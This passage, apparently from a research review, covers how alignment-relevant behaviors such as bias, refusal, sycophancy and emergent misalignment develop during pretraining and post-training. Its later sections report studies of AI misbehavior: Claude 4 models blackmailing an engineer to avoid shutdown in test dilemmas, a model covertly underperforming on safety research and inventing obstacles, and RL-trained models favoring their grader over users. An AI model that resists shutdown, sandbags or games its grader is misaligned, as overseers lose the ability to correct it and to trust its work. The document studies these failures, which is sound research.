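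A second run of DeepSeek V3.1 also stayed aligned until step 8. In Qwen3 235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. Only these two models became misaligned in both runs, while three others did in one. These step numbers also depend on the size of the test, since a larger test could detect a small difference earlier.

The content of the training data affected the timing too. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, and at a much earlier stage of learning the task. Reckless medical advice is closer than insecure code to the harms in the alignment test, so this result may be partly due to the models learning the tested behavior directly.

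*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) offers evidence for gradual change. In most of its experiments, misalignment increased logarithmically, with some fluctuations, as the loss on the narrow training data fell. But misalignment that rises smoothly as loss falls can still rise steeply over time if the loss drops quickly, as it did in some of the experiments before leveling off.

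Harmful behavior can therefore appear quickly even when the training data is held constant, at least in some large models. But its timing varies between runs and datasets, and the evidence for a matching transition inside the model is weak.

### The case for gradual change

Directions inside a model generally change gradually. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared Olmo 3's persona directions at each checkpoint with those at the end of pretraining. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity rose steadily from about 0.3 at the earliest usable checkpoint. Neighboring checkpoints had similar directions throughout, and the directions changed less as training went on.

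The four traits developed on different schedules. Steering toward evil was nearly at full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while steering toward humor was not. But the method requires coherent text, so it can't rule out that the directions first formed suddenly, before any of them could be measured.

Truth probes also improve over a long period of training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports their error at several Olmo 3 checkpoints, using a million labeled examples.

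| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (step 10,000 for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of main pretraining | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of mid-training | 0.105 | not reported |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

Mid-training of the 7B model was less than 2 percent as long as its main pretraining, yet it lowered the error by 30 percent. Possible causes include the new data and the smaller updates near the end of training. The study tested only six checkpoints from the model's main pretraining, so it could have missed a jump between them.

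Smooth averages can also hide changes in both directions. In one experiment in *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on medical questions and tested it on four other tasks. Fine-tuning switched 3.56 percent of the model's answers on those tasks from right to wrong and 3.61 percent from wrong to right. Average accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points, although about 7 percent of the answers had switched.

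*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that performance on both whole tasks and single examples also fluctuates during pretraining. It recommends averaging the weights of neighboring checkpoints or combining their answers by vote. Huang and Cai similarly found that the stories on which a model was sycophantic changed from one pretraining checkpoint to the next.

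Such flips aren't necessarily breakthroughs. If a model assigns nearly equal probabilities to two answers, a tiny change in its weights can switch its choice, and the next update may switch it back. The drops that Wang and colleagues describe are different because the loss mostly stays low afterward. To tell a lasting change from a flip, a researcher needs to test several later checkpoints and look at the probability of each answer as well as the model's final choice.

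### Applying the test to the five behaviors

The table uses one measure for each behavior, since different measures of the same behavior can have different shapes.

| Behavior and measure | Shape | Stage | Did the data change? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias: preference for male words after occupations | Sudden | First 1% of pretraining | No | Moderate: ten runs per size, but only small models |
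| Memorization: number of passages reproduced exactly | Gradual | Throughout pretraining | No | Strong for Pythia, limited elsewhere |
| Truthfulness: accuracy of truth probes | Mostly gradual | Pretraining and mid-training | Only at mid-training | Moderate: few checkpoints and single runs |
| Refusal: share of harmful requests refused | Large change between released versions | Mostly SFT | Yes | Strong for the stage, weak for the shape |
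| Sycophancy: capitulation to a stated opinion | Jump in some lineages, no trend in others | Often mid-training or SFT | Yes, where it jumped | Moderate: many lineages, usually one run each |

*Social bias* comes closest to passing because the shift recurred across seeds while the data stayed the same. But the shift's steepness is uncertain because Pythia has only a few checkpoints between steps 100 and 1,000.

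Memorization can look sudden for a single passage, but not across the training data. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that models memorized different examples at different steps, and that improvements on related tests followed after a delay. It found no case of a model memorizing most of its training data at once and later making a leap on new problems.

Ravfogel and colleagues saw a sudden phase in the development of *truthfulness* in their toy model, but a more gradual rise in Pythia. Factual recall may be more abrupt. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that Pythia's accuracy on trivia questions rose suddenly, at about the time its predictions stopped moving closer to those based on simple phrase counts from the training text. But accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong, so this result doesn't meet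 the second condition.

*Refusal* changes most when the training data change, but comparisons of released versions, such as the one by Latif and colleagues, can't show how quickly it changes within SFT. Labunets found that OLMo 2's internal refusal direction after SFT was already very similar to the one in the finished assistant. Most of that direction's development happened between two released checkpoints, so this evidence can't show how quickly it developed either. Saving checkpoints every few steps during SFT, and repeating the run with several seeds, would show whether refusal develops suddenly.

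*Sycophancy* can emerge in different patterns, as Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon show, and the jump in Olmo 3's capitulation coincided with new training data. Deference may jump without such a change. Huang and Cai cite an anonymous 2026 study in which OLMo 2 began to follow suggested answers within a few billion tokens of pretraining. Induction heads form at about the same point in other models and could help a model copy a suggested answer, but similar timing doesn't show that they cause deference. Removing these heads from checkpoints just after the change would test whether they do.

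## Does brief post-training account for most aligned behavior?

A small amount of post-training can give a base model the style of an assistant and, with the right examples, make it refuse harmful requests. It accounts for less of a model's skill at mathematics, and alignment training often fails to carry over to situations unlike its examples. Post-training is also less brief than it was in 2023. The longest runs are now major projects, and some unwanted behavior grows during them.

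### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether brief post-training is enough, using a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters. The model's only post-training was supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in total. The researchers took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing dataset. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers shared one style.

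Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They preferred LIMA's answer or called it a tie in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. These results were striking at the time because LIMA had been fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, without RL.

It is weaker evidence about safety. Only 13 of the examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a request. The model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to give an unsafe answer when that intent was implicit.

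### Three claims under one name

Researchers have since used the hypothesis to support three different claims:

- *Few examples suffice.* A developer can align a base model with a small dataset.
- *Little in the model changes.* Alignment adjusts word choice or a small part of the network and leaves the rest alone.
- *The change is easily lost.* A little further training, or an unusual prompt, brings back the earlier behavior.

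These claims often appear together, but none implies another. A small number of examples can cause a large change. In the experiment by Zbib and colleagues, training on 320 refusals made Llama 3 8B refuse every test prompt, including the harmless ones it had previously answered. A long post-training process can also leave part of a model almost unchanged, as Meta's did with Llama 3.1's representation of simple truths.

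How well a behavior lasts is a separate question from how much training produced it. Lu and colleagues compared OLMo 2 branches that had the same SFT but later lost different amounts of refusal, so the number of SFT examples can't explain the difference. A change can also be easy to undo even if it took a lot of training to produce. Commercial assistants go through far more post-training than LIMA did, yet fine-tuning on one novelist's books made several of them recite text by other writers.

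A study that supports one of the claims therefore leaves the other two open.

### Prompting instead of training

If alignment only selects a style, a good prompt should be able to select that style without training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a method called URIAL, which placed a general instruction and three example exchanges before each user's question. The example answers acknowledged the question, gave details in an organized list and ended with a summary that included a safety warning.

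The evaluation rated responses to 1,000 instructions for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. With this prompt, strong base models matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct, which was trained with SFT, and Llama 2 70B Chat, which was trained with both SFT and RL.

Lin and colleagues also measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words:

1. The chat model answers a question, always choosing its most probable next token.
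2. At each position, the base model receives the question and the chat model's answer up to that point.
3. The researchers check how highly the base model ranks the token that the chat model chose next.

For Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7 percent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 percent. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's top choices already included "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about its size. The tokens that changed most were words such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "cannot".

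These percentages make the change in behavior look smaller than it is, because they give every token equal weight. Two models could agree on 99 of the 100 tokens in a refusal and differ only on the one that determines whether the user gets help. The test also gives the base model the chat model's preceding words at each step, and once an answer begins with "I cannot", a base model will probably continue with a refusal too.

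The URIAL results have a different limit, which is that they show only what a base model can be prompted to do. According to Lin and colleagues, an unprompted base model may repeat the question or invent more questions instead of answering. A developer who wants safe behavior under any prompt can't rely on users to include URIAL's three examples.

### Safety in the opening words

Post-training affects the beginning of a response most. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the base and chat models' predictions grew more alike as the answer went on. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) reports the same pattern in safety training, which often mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. This helps explain why a model's refusals can be reliable in ordinary tests but still brittle.

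However, the pattern depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that presents the training material in stages. Across three models, the staged version reduced the probability of unsafe text about three times as much in total. It kept its advantage well into the response, with an average reduction of 9.0 on the paper's scale between the 20th and 100th tokens, compared with 3.3 for ordinary DPO.

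Models also continue to register harm after the opening of a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations separated harmful responses from harmless ones more clearly as the responses grew longer. The signal was strong at the special tokens that mark the start of an assistant's turn and much weaker at the tokens of the response. A model may therefore have the information it needs to stop partway through a harmful answer but not use it by default, in which case the shallow part is the link between recognizing harm and acting on it.

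### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They defined a superficial change as one that affects only the last step of the network, which turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token:

token scores = (*W* + Δ*W*) × *h*

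Here *h* is the base model's final activations, *W* is its original output layer and Δ*W* is the change. The researchers trained Δ*W* to make the base model's predictions match those of the finished chat model and kept every other weight fixed. Training could therefore change which words the model produced, but not how it computed *h* from the text.

The table shows their results for Llama 2 13B, along with results for two other simple methods. Higher is better for math and TruthfulQA, and lower is better for the other two tests.

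| Version | Math (GSM8K) | Harmful answers (AdvBench) | Toxicity (ToxiGen) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Base model with the URIAL prompt | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Base model trained on LIMA's examples | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Base model with a new output layer | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Finished chat model | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

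The new output layer removed harmful and toxic answers as completely as full post-training did, but it produced only about two-thirds of the improvement on TruthfulQA and slightly less of the improvement in math. The gap on TruthfulQA was much smaller for the 7B model (0.66 versus 0.68 for the chat model), so the shortfall in truthfulness varies with the model.

A math problem asking for the total price of three kinds of pastry illustrates what was missing. The base model added the prices per dozen. With the new output layer, the model worked through the problem in steps, like the chat model, and found the correct cost of each kind. But it then added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694.

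A shallow change was enough to remove harmful answers, but training on the 1,000 examples in the LIMA row, nearly all of them about ordinary requests, was not. That training raised the 7B model's rate of harmful answers from 0.66 to 0.84. The new output layer needed the predictions of a fully post-trained chat model to learn its shallow change.

The safety result also fits the evidence that models learn to recognize harm during pretraining. An output layer can select refusals for harmful requests only if the activations below it already distinguish those requests from harmless ones. But AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so the result doesn't measure over-refusal.

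Chen and colleagues also found that after further fine-tuning had removed a model's safety training, attaching the separately stored output layer restored 88 percent of the effect. So at least some of what fine-tuning removes is easy to restore.

### Skills that keep improving

The main objection to the hypothesis is that many abilities go on improving long after a model has learned the format. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on math, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. They used between 100 and 10,000 examples, depending on the task, and found that performance roughly followed a power law:

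performance ∝ *D*^(1/*b*)

*D* is the number of examples, and *b* depends on the model and task. If *b* were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.8. The score can't keep rising this way indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, but the curve didn't show the early plateau that LIMA might lead one to expect.

The researchers then sorted the mistakes that Llama 3 models made. Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling with 1,000 examples and with the full training sets.

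They also found a problem with LIMA's evaluation method. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 math problems. The math copy solved 46.5 percent of the test problems and the LIMA copy only 14.7 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it chose the LIMA copy's answer 84.4 percent of the time and the math copy's only 0.24 percent. Such comparisons can reward style so heavily that they hide whether an answer is correct. The effect may have been smaller in LIMA's own evaluation, where most judges were people and the questions were more varied.

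None of these tasks measures refusal or sycophancy, and it isn't clear which of them safety behaviors should resemble. Learning to refuse plainly harmful requests seems closer to learning a format, which would explain why models pick it up in a few training steps. Keeping a correct answer when a user cites a false medical study requires judging the claim, which is more like a skill. That would fit the SycEval results, in which SFT made models firmer in math but not in medicine.

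### A definition in bits

Part of this dispute comes from the words "knowledge" and "abilities", which *LIMA* doesn't define. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measurable quantity. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it:

*C*(*T*, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task *T*

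*C*(*T*, δ | θ) = the same, if the program can also use a model with weights θ

The hypothesis then says that for many useful tasks, the complexity is high without a pretrained model and low with one.

Without a language model, a program that solves most of the math problems in GSM8K would have to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a solution. With a language model, the program only has to contain what it adds to the model, such as a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. The researchers compressed prompts and examples using the model's predictions. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten, so text that the model predicts well takes up very little space.

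The study started from a version of Olmo 3 32B saved before mid-training. Without help, the three models studied solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the problems. Adding a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2 percent. The complexity of reaching that score with this model is therefore at most 4,358 bits. It could be lower, because no general method can find the shortest program.

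A score of 78.4 percent took a program of about 151 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as long as the program that scored 6 points lower. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this result to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program can produce most of the improvement even if the last part requires a much longer one, so whether adaptation looks superficial depends on the target score.

In their measurements, the pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best math score, while programs longer than 10,000 bits hardly helped the post-trained version. On this account, post-training greatly reduces the information needed to get a good score that pretraining already made possible. Some of this reduction may come from practice for the benchmark, because the developers included GSM8K's training problems in post-training.

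The definition clarifies the debate, but the study measured math, translation and instruction following, and no safety behavior. The definition also counts only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A few hundred bytes might be enough to make a base model refuse exactly the right requests, but a developer might still need a very large dataset to find those bytes.

### Choosing among characters

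Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) take a middle view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting a text often requires predicting the person who wrote it, and that post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. All three work at Anthropic, and they credit the general idea to earlier writers.

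This view fits the finding that directions for traits such as sycophancy form early in Olmo 3's pretraining and can still steer the finished model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a variant of this view in which post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many people's characters, so the Assistant may inherit values nobody chose.

The persona view predicts how training on one kind of answer will affect others. In its strictest form, each training example works as evidence about who is speaking:

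new odds = old odds × P(answer | malicious character) ÷ P(answer | helpful character)

To take invented numbers, if the odds that the Assistant is malicious are 1 to 1,000, and a malicious character is 50 times as likely as a benign one to slip a security flaw into a user's code, then one such example raises the odds to 1 to 20. Marks and colleagues think this strict version goes too far, but it shows why narrow training could have broad effects.

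Training a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, an effect called emergent misalignment. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The answers are identical in both cases and differ only in what they imply about the character who gives them. An account based on style or format alone doesn't predict this result.

There is also evidence from models' internal representations. Marks and colleagues cite work on a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Other researchers found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

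Other results suggest that post-training can build traits as well as select them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the characters' traits carried over to the Assistant. This transfer supports the idea that models represent people and the Assistant in overlapping ways. But some of the traits were arbitrary, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. Pretraining text is unlikely to contain a coherent character with that habit, so fine-tuning probably did more than select an existing one.

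Post-training can also affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. If it landed heads, the user would give the model a probability puzzle, and if it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. In many versions of this test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. If post-training only refined the Assistant character, it shouldn't change the result of a coin flip in the user's message. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles how complete their account is.

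Their account is also hard to refute. When an assistant makes a mistake no person would make, such as contradicting itself about whether 3 + 5 equals 8, they suggest that the underlying model was trying to portray a sensible character and failed. That may be right, but if the account can explain both humanlike and unhumanlike behavior, it has to be tested in other ways. One test is whether a trait that appears in one setting also appears in others, as it would in a consistent character.

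### Reasons and generalization

Anthropic ran this kind of test after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting the problem in older Claude models. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of harmful actions in three such dilemmas.

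| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples very similar to the test made little difference when the examples showed only the right action. Adding the reasons for the action helped much more. The advice data never put the AI itself in a dilemma, but it worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on the advice data also did better on a broader audit, whereas training on the dilemmas reduced misbehavior on the test but not on held-out audits.

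A small dataset was therefore enough, but only when it was carefully made. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19 percent, barely better than with no added training. If one revision of the answers matters this much, the number of examples alone is a poor guide to the effect of training on them.

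Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the original problem came mostly from gaps in safety training, which had consisted largely of ordinary conversations. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations, the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

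They therefore also tried changing those expectations. They trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then applied ordinary SFT. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model must have generalized from them. The improvement persisted through subsequent RL, but that RL was also meant to make the model less harmful, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would last through a long run of RL on coding or mathematics.

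Generalization was still a problem in December, when Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is one of the three researchers who proposed the persona selection model. If post-training reliably selected one consistent character, that character's values should appear in unfamiliar situations too. Where they don't, either the selection is incomplete or the model has learned a habit tied to the training context.

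### Is post-training still brief?

Some useful post-training is very short. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to invent training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and they also helped on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for and in simulated conversations with many turns. Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive RL on other tasks.

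Post-training a full assistant takes far more than LIMA's 750,000 tokens of examples. The two rounds of SFT for Olmo 3 7B Instruct used almost 49 billion tokens, about 65,000 times as many. Token counts are also a poor measure of the compute RL needs, because RL requires many scored attempts at each task.

Post-training has become a major undertaking at the leading companies. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes a modern process with many rounds, each of which generates new answers, scores them and trains on the results. Lambert says that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly moving out of reach for most groups, much as pretraining had by the start of 2023.

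Mid-training also blurs the boundary between pre-training and post-training. In a podcast summarized by Zhang Yaqi in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra estimated that synthetic reasoning data in mid-training brings a model 80 percent of the way to its final RL checkpoint. The estimate is informal, but if it is even roughly right, comparing a recent base model with its assistant version misses much of the assistant's training.

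More post-training could also change which account is correct. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to learn behavior that doesn't come from any character in the pretraining text. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they had not noticed their account becoming less useful, but they find it plausible that this will happen.

### Traits that grow during reinforcement learning

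Three studies from the second half of 2026 looked at how long RL affects a model's behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) asked whether RL teaches a model to please whatever grades it. This is usually hard to test because a good answer satisfies both the grader and the user, whichever the model has learned to serve.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one RL run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often.

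Every version received the same kind of added beliefs, so the amount of earlier RL is the most likely cause of the difference. But the result comes from a single run, and safety training might have weakened the trend.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a different trait in the company's model GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as capabilities research and about 10 percent when they presented it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

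The gap widened during RL and was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The training that gave the model its objections may have worked as intended while something else taught it to act on them covertly, but the study doesn't separate the two.

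Both traits strengthened as RL continued, which is hard to explain if post-training only selects a format. The persona view could still explain them, since human writing includes many people who tell examiners what they want to hear or quietly withhold effort. RL might have made such characters more likely, or it might have taught the model these strategies from scratch. Repeating the comparison between grader and user on a base model would help distinguish these possibilities, because a tendency that was already there should be detectable before RL begins.

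*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why traits spread during RL. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. To illustrate the basic pressure, suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, and four of them show some trait. If those four score higher on average than the other four, training makes the trait more common, even if something else about the attempts earned the points.

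The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work in many environments. A trick that exploits a flaw in one coding test earns a reward only on that test, while working out what the grader rewards and providing it can earn a reward on all of them. Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training helped good behavior generalize. By the same logic, more varied RL could help reward-seeking generalize, unless the graders penalize it.
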